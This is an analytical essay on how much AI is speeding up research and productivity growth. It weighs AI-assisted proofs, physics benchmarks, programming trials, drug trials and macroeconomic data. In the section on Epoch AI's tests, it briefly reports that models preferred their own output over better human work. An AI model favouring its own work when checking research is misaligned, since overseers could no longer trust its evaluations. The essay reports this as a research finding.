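They also think it more likely that AI will accelerate first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. Those are the skills AI research needs most. Lasting TFP growth of 3% would require AI to keep improving at research in slower fields such as biology too.

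## Whether AI is already making research more productive

AI has gone furthest as a researcher in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes six months of results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, an 1859 claim about prime numbers, is another of the seven prize problems. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

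We can't measure research productivity from a list of solved problems unless we also know how much work people still did and what they would have achieved without AI.

### What people still did

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude developed the arguments and did more and more of the work.

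People did less of the work in a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. David Turturean, a researcher at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, built the AI system, gave it the problem and checked the results. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, though the proof drew on earlier work by several mathematicians.

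Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described a similar division of labour in November 2026, when they posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas, and the three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified them.

Less famous papers may matter more for productivity, because there are so many of them. Some now include a statement on how their authors used AI. For *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found the first proof, and the researchers then simplified it with the model's help, checked it and rewrote it. The main ideas in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came out of discussions with the same model. For *Inapproximability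 of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), the researchers already had a proof and asked the model to extend it to a harder case. It also drafted a second argument, which they completely rewrote. These statements show that AI contributes to ordinary research, but not how much faster it makes the work, because none of them gives the hours that people spent or would have spent without AI.

The computing needed to find a new result can be very cheap. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each on a problem that had been open for years. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's usual prices, according to a statement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That would pay a mathematician for about a week. But the figure excludes the cost of the people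 who turned the arguments into manuscripts, and it seems to leave out whatever the company spent on problems its model failed to solve.

It is harder to say what would have happened without AI. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results relied on recent human ideas without properly citing them. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's proof, but if it holds up, AI may have brought the result forward by months rather than decades.

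People also don't understand all the new proofs. Alpöge's consists of 17 million lines of computer code, and he chose not to release Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which is over 250,000 pages long (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, came with a 199-page paper. Experts have since worked through that proof and found many familiar ideas in a new combination, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

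Mathematicians can build on a theorem as soon as they know it is true, but they usually learn more from the method of proof. Most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had proved results that assumed it, so the method is probably more valuable here than confirmation of the result. An AI might be able to reuse a method that no person has understood, but nobody has yet shown this for a proof of this size.

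### Calculations and whole projects in physics

Two tests from autumn 2026 gave some of the same AI models different amounts of a physicist's job. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. The models could search the web and write programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts rechecked and found errors in their own solutions.

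But people had already done an important part of the work. They had picked questions worth asking and turned each into a calculation with a single answer, usually by changing something in a problem they had solved before. Chandra and colleagues write that current models are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard, and that the models tend to suggest problems physicists find dull. They admit these are impressions from experience that they can't quantify.

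In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) had models do much more of the research themselves. Forty-two physicists turned their own past research into 56 projects, which had originally taken more than 8,000 hours, or roughly 140 hours each. For each project, the model got the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start, then had ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The paper passed only if its numbers matched the physicist's and it met the physicist's essential criteria.

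Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27%), and GPT-6 Astra passed 23%. Opus got the right numbers in 46% of its attempts, but about two in five of those attempts still produced an unacceptable paper.

Physicists read all 168 attempts from a second run of GPT-6 Astra, at a slightly lower effort setting, to find out why it failed. In 48% of the failures it reasoned carelessly, for example by checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34% it misjudged what mattered, such as the main source of error in an experiment. It seldom lacked knowledge of physics. The physicists also found nine attempts that the graders had failed by mistake. Correcting these raised the run's pass rate from 15% to 20%. The other models' scores may also be too low, since nobody has checked them in this way.

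The gap between 98% and 27% suggests that AI has automated a lot of calculation in theoretical physics but much less of running a project. A physicist who chooses the question and hands over the calculations could still save several days on a project that the model would have failed alone. The scores are also rising quickly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passing 7% of the attempts, its successor GPT-6 Sol 14%, and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%.

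### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials measure time saved better, because they compare similar work done with and without AI. The best-known one comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they needed to do on large open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

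The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had made them faster, by 20%.

METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with better AI tools and published the results in February 2026. This time, 57 programmers did more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also been in the first trial, AI cut the time taken by 18%, though the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 newcomers, AI cut it by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

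METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. These were presumably often the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the trial measured its effect only on the rest. This problem gets worse as AI gets more useful, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

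Much less trial evidence comes from laboratories. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Few in either group completed the core set of biology tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain that too. The trial helps show whether AI can replace practical training, but it provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, who need different help.

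All three trials used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gains today. METR's finding about self-reports is probably less out of date. Skilled people badly misjudged how much AI changed their speed, and were wrong even about whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

### More papers from scientists who use AI

Observational studies cover far more people than any trial. In the largest, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of about 41 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025 relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and papers that cited the same AI-assisted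 work were less likely to cite one another.

The factor of three can't be the effect of AI alone. Scientists with large teams, plenty of data and good funding are more likely to use AI, and they would publish more even without it. Also, for most of the period, "AI" meant specialised machine learning rather than a model that can write a program or draft a paper.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, published by Kusumegi and colleagues in Science in December 2025, looked specifically at language models. The researchers analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024, and estimated from the wording of abstracts when each author started using a language model. They then compared the change in these authors' output with that of authors who had not started. Output rose by about 36% on arXiv, which covers mostly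 physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology site bioRxiv and by 60% on the social science site SSRN. This comparison is fairer than a simple one between users and non-users, but people may take up a writing tool just when they have a lot to write up, and the method can miss authors who edit the model's text carefully.

A language model can increase the number of papers just by making them quicker to write. If output rises by 36% and the average paper adds 26% less to knowledge, total progress is unchanged. This is a concern because Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with it. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, and now that anyone can produce it, editors and readers have to spend more time finding out which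 papers are good.

Narrower research could also reduce the value of each paper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews two ways AI might narrow research. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it may draw scientists towards subjects that others have already explored. Scientists with similar tools may also converge on the same ideas and duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ.

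Their own model adds the effect of competition. A firm can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which usually works but brings a small advance, or from distant ones, which usually fails but can bring a large advance. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first firms become more ambitious. But AI also helps their competitors. As more research is automated, innovations arrive faster, so a firm has less time to profit from a breakthrough before another one replaces it. Past a certain level of automation, firms can therefore return to small, safe improvements. Total progress may still speed up because the improvements come more often, but in some of the simulations it slows down.

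The economist Joshua Gans reaches the opposite conclusion in other theoretical work, finding that weak AI favours incremental research and that only very capable AI encourages scientists to explore. The data are also inconclusive. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language-model users cited a wider variety of earlier work, including more books and less-cited papers. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also seems to have broadened research. Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structure was already known. This is better evidence of a real effect than a count of papers by AI users, because it compares proteins rather than scientists who chose different tools.

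One much-cited study that appeared to solve the measurement problem can't be relied on, though its numbers still turn up in arguments about AI and growth. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student released in 2024, reported that a large company gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order. With the tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. No other study has provided comparable evidence from inside an industrial laboratory.

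### Measuring automation inside AI companies

AI companies report larger gains than any trial has found. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI writes half of all new code at Google. But the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves. If writing code takes a fifth of an engineer's day and AI does half of it instantly, the engineer saves a tenth of the day, minus the time spent reading what the AI wrote.

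Engineers may also overestimate their own speed-ups. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed. If Anthropic's engineers overestimate by the same proportion, their reported fourfold gain is about 2.7-fold. I would not put much weight on that number, because the tools have changed so much since early 2025. But a correction of that size would cut the gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 9% to about 6%, further below the 15% or so that self-sustaining acceleration seems to require.

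Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures for a fuller picture. Some would involve comparing teams with and without AI, or recording how researchers divide their time. Others rely on figures that companies already have, such as the number of researchers, how they divide computing power between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. They recommend tracking several measures together because any one of them can be misleading.

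The capital share is the closest of these to the automated share f in the explosion condition. If machine work and human work substitute for each other moderately well (σ = 1), the share of research spending that goes to machines doing research tasks equals f. If σ is below 1, automated tasks make up a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper, so the capital share understates f. A company calculating this share would also have to leave out spending on chips for experiments, which can be high even if people do all the research.

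Most tests cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. To test more of these, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

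One small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and work that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee time. It is more worrying that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that used AI to check research done by AI would face this problem immediately.

### Why cheap checking matters

How much time AI saves depends on how often it succeeds and how long it takes to find out. Suppose a researcher lets AI try a task once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the AI has failed. Let p be the chance of success and c the time needed for checking, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. The average time is then c + (1 − p), and the researcher works faster by a factor of:

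speed-up = 1 ÷ (c + 1 − p)

The table uses the best success rates from the two physics tests.

| Chance of success | Checking takes no time | Checking takes 10% as long as the task | Checking takes 50% as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% (calculations) | 50 times | 8.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 27% (whole projects) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |

When checking is slow, even an AI that is nearly always right can't quite double a researcher's speed, and one that is usually wrong slows the researcher down. The formula underestimates the benefit of AI when a failed attempt contains something useful, and overestimates it when the researcher misses a bad result.

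Mathematics is close to the first column. Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, strict program can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several independent versions of this checker, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Specialists confirmed the proof the day after he announced it. They still had to check that the code stated the right hypothesis, but that is a tiny part of the work.

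When checking takes almost no effort, a low success rate hardly matters either. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 of them will produce at least one success 99% of the time. Programmers with good automatic tests can also make many attempts and keep one that passes. But the head of Physical Superintelligence, the company behind the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, points out that physicists have to confirm their calculations by experiment (UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*).

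In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified about 380,000 of them as stable enough to be worth trying to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Before a manufacturer can use a material, somebody has to make it and measure its properties, and having more candidates doesn't speed up that work. Choosing better candidates can help by reducing the number of wasted experiments.

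### Drugs designed with AI

Drug companies keep better records of success and failure than most industries. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs, or about 88%, had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. The historical average is 40% to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average.

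They calculated that if these rates held and phase 3 trials succeeded as often as usual, a drug entering trials would have a 9% to 18% chance of reaching the market, instead of 5% to 10%. That would roughly double the output of clinical research. But the phase 2 success rate is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Companies also choose which drugs to call AI-discovered, and some of the early ones aimed at biological targets that scientists already understood well.

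Results since then have been mixed. AI helped find Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and the protein it acts on. In a 71-patient phase 2 trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the result. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in two large phase 3 trials that Takeda reported in December 2025. An eczema drug from BenevolentAI failed to relieve symptoms in a 2023 trial.

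These drugs suggest that AI can design good molecules. There is much less evidence that it can identify the right proteins to target, and picking the wrong target is a common reason drugs fail in phase 2. Research cited by Bazzichi and colleagues finds that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to rule out false leads. This gain is useful to the industry, but it depends on the human experts that full automation would replace.

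### From research gains to TFP

The fields with the most impressive results are only loosely connected to TFP. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, and over a long enough period it probably will. But Hindustan Times expects no immediate practical use for the Riemann hypothesis. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is a negative result, which saves researchers from pursuing one approach to faster quantum computing. Physical Superintelligence currently makes its money by optimising data centres with its tools, which could raise productivity much sooner than the proof.

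Even a better algorithm may change little in practice. Computer scientists had wanted a minimum-spanning-tree method like that of Khanna, Putterman and Song for decades, but it is faster than the best earlier method only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis may be more useful. The hypothesis set a limit on how fast computers can solve a type of logic problem that matters in chip design and logistics, and probably thousands of papers relied on it, according to Port in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*. But an algorithm that beats such a limit on enormous problems can still be slower than existing software on the problems companies have.

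For TFP, a moderate gain across all of research would matter more than a huge gain in mathematics alone. Suppose AI now saves the average researcher 18% of their time, as it did for the returning programmers in METR's second trial. Each would get 22% more done, and with λ at 1, TFP growth would rise from 1% to 1.22% a year before ideas started getting harder to find. The 18% figure is generous for laboratory science and may well be too low for software. An increase in growth that small would not stand out in the TFP statistics, so AI could already be making research this much more productive.

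## How long discoveries take to raise measured productivity

A discovery raises TFP only once firms use it to produce more from the same inputs. Before that, somebody may have to test it, get it approved, build a plant to make it, and teach people to work with it. The longer this takes, the smaller the jump in growth. Suppose a set of inventions eventually raises TFP by 10%. That gain adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over 30 years, and 1.9 points if it arrives over five, almost enough to triple growth of 1%.

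### From the laboratory to the factory

New drugs typically take ten to fifteen years to reach patients. Insilico began work on rentosertib, its lung drug, in 2019 and had chosen a molecule by early 2021, which is unusually quick. Human trials began late that year, and phase 2 results were published in 2025. A larger trial and a regulator's review commonly take another four or five years, so even without setbacks the drug would reach the market around 2030. If AI had designed the molecule overnight, patients would still have waited about nine years. GDP would then include sales of the drug, but not the value to patients of breathing more easily.

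Industrial technologies can take longer. Chipmakers print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, a method researchers first demonstrated in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML shipped prototype machines in 2006, and phones containing chips made this way went on sale in 2019. Even when a process already works, building a factory for it takes years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024.

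### Electricity and computers

Technologies with many uses also have to spread from firm to firm. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives dates for electricity and computers. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920, and its largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but the effect of computers didn't appear in the productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households.

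Part of the delay was the time it took to reorganise work. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The bigger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The economist Joël Blit makes the same point about the internet in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*. Barnes & Noble used it to track stock and help customers find books on the shelves, while Amazon rebuilt bookselling around it.

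These dates somewhat exaggerate how slowly firms adopt new technologies, because the technologies were still improving. Even a firm eager to reorganise couldn't have run the office software of 1995 on a 1971 microprocessor. The lags include both decades of further invention, which AI might speed up, and decades of people adjusting.

### Whether AI is spreading faster

Research cited in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* found that workers took up generative AI after ChatGPT's release about as fast as they had taken up computers after the launch of the IBM PC. Computers then took roughly another decade to raise productivity noticeably. In the euro area, the share of workers using AI at work has doubled since 2024, to over 50%, Koranyi reports in *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says*.

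Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of businesses in that survey said they used AI. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share below 20% at the time. Yotzov and colleagues suspect that junior staff answer the Census survey and may not know what the rest of the firm is doing.

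Either way, most use is light. Employees in a related American survey used AI at work for an average of 1.8 hours a week. That is 4.5% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would rise by only about 4.5%. AI has reached workplaces quickly, but few firms have yet reorganised in the way that allowed electricity and computers to raise productivity.

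### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, in a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Statisticians count the hours that staff spend redesigning a firm's processes around AI, but don't count the new processes as investment, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the error reverses, because statisticians credit the extra output from the new processes to TFP.

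In the example below, an economy has a fixed number of workers and machines, and its technology improves by about 1% a year. For four years firms divert some of their resources to reorganisation. Each unit they divert raises annual output by 0.2 units from the following year onward.

| Year | Output if nobody reorganised | Spent on reorganising | Extra output from earlier reorganising | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
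| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 101 | 2 | 0 | 99.0 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 102 | 4 | 0.4 | 98.4 | −0.6% |
| 3 | 103 | 4 | 1.2 | 100.2 | +1.8% |
| 4 | 104 | 2 | 2.0 | 104.0 | +3.8% |
| 5 | 105 | 0 | 2.4 | 107.4 | +3.3% |

True TFP grows about 1% every year. Measured TFP first falls, then grows at more than 3% for two years, partly because people have gone back to producing things that statisticians count. After year 5, measured growth returns to 1%. So the J-curve can hide progress early on and later make an ordinary technology look for a while as if it had tripled TFP growth.

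Syverson and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error that could exceed 10%. He rightly concludes that slow measured growth doesn't show that AI is having no effect, but we would also see slow growth if firms were spending heavily on AI projects that never pay off. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said, "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI... Maybe not" (quoted by Fortune (2026)).

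### Free services, better services and data centres

Much of what people do with AI never enters GDP. People use it more at home than at work, according to Yotzov and colleagues. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, they get a similar service, but GDP is $300 lower.

Paid services cause a different problem. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort their estimates. Suppose AI lets a law firm halve its fee for a standard contract. If statisticians miss the price cut, they will record half as much legal work even though the firm writes as many contracts as before. Statisticians may also mistake a price increase for inflation when it reflects a better product. Software prices have risen recently,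 and Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think new AI features may be part of the reason.

Data-centre construction counts as investment, so it raises GDP immediately, whether or not anyone finds a productive use for the AI. Spending on imported equipment, however, adds nothing to GDP. In Canada, purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but 75% of the equipment was imported. Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters.

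A boom in data centre construction doesn't automatically raise productivity, because it adds hours worked as well as output. Output per hour rises during construction only if the builders and engineers produce more per hour than the average worker. Once the data centres are running, they raise labour productivity through capital deepening. They raise TFP only if they add more to output than growth accounting attributes to capital of that value. A half-used data centre lowers TFP.

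### Whether AI explains the recent rise

American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI was now partly responsible. Output had grown strongly, and the government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Fortune reports. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and wrote that the economy was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

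Later data weaken the case for this reading. The jobs revision removed about 400,000 jobs out of roughly 159 million, which changes output per worker by only about a quarter of 1%. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also lowered its estimates of hours worked, but the reductions began in the second quarter of 2024, so they raised measured productivity in 2024 as well as in 2025. Official labor productivity growth was 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% the year before, and TFP growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. In a harvest phase, measured TFP growth should have risen. One year is too noisy to rule out Brynjolfsson's account, but the 2025 data give it little support.

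The timing also makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. The acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while investment in AI was still small. Syverson notes that it coincided with a rise in job-switching and business formation after the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, but they expect the effect to become large and persistent.

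CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let them go. This would raise output per hour, but the gains would stop once the extra workers were gone. Because the faster growth has lasted four years, this is unlikely to explain all of it.

If AI were the cause, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Contributions rose more in sectors with higher AI adoption, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because productivity growth there rose sharply despite little use of AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, though Syverson warns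 that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is "thin statistical ice". His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so it includes the disruption of the pandemic.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) uses more detailed industries and a later starting point. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points a year faster. But industries such as software were growing fast long before generative AI. Adoption explained only about 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than the information sector's, despite lower reported use of AI. Soto and colleagues also find faster growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but the gap has not clearly widened over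 time.

The best recent evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the paper's figures imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, which makes the sector about 7% of the economy. Six extra points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth. That is about 40% of the increase in the national rate, from an average of 1.2% since 2010 to 2.2% last year.

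But this is only one year of data, and the sector sells AI as well as using it. Its output per worker would rise if customers bought more computing from newly built data centres, even if no programmer worked any faster. Measured TFP for the sector would help separate these two sources of growth, but the St. Louis Fed's comparison covers only output per worker.

### What executives report

According to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026), about 80% of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Their answers are useful because executives are well placed to see gains that sector averages hide.

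Executives in the four countries expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. That is less than half a point a year, which would raise growth of 2.2% by only about a fifth. Yotzov and colleagues nevertheless describe the expected gains as huge and conclude that AI will roughly double American productivity growth. American executives may expect more than the four-country average. The survey also can't capture very large effects, because executives chose between "small" and "large" impacts, which the researchers counted as 2.5% and 7.5%. A firm expecting a 30% gain would count as 7.5%. Employees who answered the same question were much less optimistic about productivity than executives.

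In other Federal Reserve research, executives did report gains, but these were larger than the gains researchers found in measures such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations" (Fortune, 2026). Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

The evidence suggests that AI may now be helping to sustain the productivity pickup but didn't start it. The task-formula estimate based on Korinek and colleagues' figures implies that AI has added at most about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth since 2024. Even if all of that showed up in the statistics, it would account for less than a third of the 0.7-point rise in labour productivity growth.

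The newest figures don't show a further acceleration. Productivity grew at an annualised 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, down from the government's first estimate of 0.8% (Quartz (2026)). Even with the much stronger third quarter, growth over the past year was 2.1%, about the same as the average since late 2019. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, calculated a similar rate for the year to mid-2026 and found it only slightly above the trend from 2004 to 2019. In the latest release, labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. Automation could cause such a fall, but so could higher profit margins.

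### How AI could shorten the lags

AI may be able to do some of the work of its own adoption, unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories that used them. Soto and colleagues divide the cost of using AI into the price of running it and the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is harder to observe and often high. An AI agent that can work unsupervised for days could connect those systems, convert old records into a usable form and write instructions for staff. Inference Magazine expects most deployment difficulties to shrink as models get better at long tasks. It forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

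Firms also need less new equipment to adopt AI than they did to adopt electricity, because they can rent AI over the internet. Employees often start using it before their managers have a plan. But reorganising a firm means deciding who loses a job or a department, which AI can't easily do. People inside a firm can delay these decisions for years, and competition from new firms built around AI may speed them up more than better software would.

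Robots and automated laboratories could shorten the physical stages. A laboratory that runs day and night can do several times as many experiments as one that operates only during working hours, and robots might build plants faster. Amodei has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments researchers can run to remain the main limit in most fields. For a drug like rentosertib, faster design with AI can save at most another two years or so, because the other nine go to testing and approval. Better predictions of which drugs will work could save more time, because companies would run fewer trials that fail.

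If every invention takes equally long to raise productivity, the lag delays faster growth without reducing it. For example, if AI tripled the number of good drugs entering trials this year, and each took nine years to reach the market, three times as many would arrive nine years from now. The jump in growth is smaller when inventions that appear together spread at different speeds, because their gains then arrive over many years instead of all at once.

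### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Governments already control how quickly new discoveries come into use in medicine, and they could do so in other fields. If the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, a hospital can't diagnose more patients than its doctors have time to review, however quickly AI reads the scans. Inference Magazine expects that people will have to remain liable for what AI systems do, so someone will have to supervise those systems.

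Opposition to data centres could limit the supply of computing power. CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* reports that November's midterm elections brought a backlash against rapid construction, and that the mayor of Oakland has joined a movement to ban new data centres locally. Local bans may mostly move construction elsewhere unless many places adopt them, but a central bank can slow the whole boom. The AI build-out is pushing up prices, and CNA reports that the Federal Reserve may have to restrain it to control inflation. Klein argues that higher interest rates might be worthwhile anyway, because spreading the investment over more years would reduce the risk of a crash.

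AI companies might also slow themselves down, or ask governments to make them do so, as Amodei did in November. A delay of a few months in training the next model would hardly affect TFP over the next few years, since most firms still make little use of the models they already have. A lasting limit on using AI to develop AI would matter far more. In the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere gives a total of 1.33, which is enough for growth to accelerate. If a rule limited automation to half of software research, the total would be 0.83 and growth would not explode. Firms could still adopt existing AI under such a rule, so the productivity gains from ordinary automation would continue.

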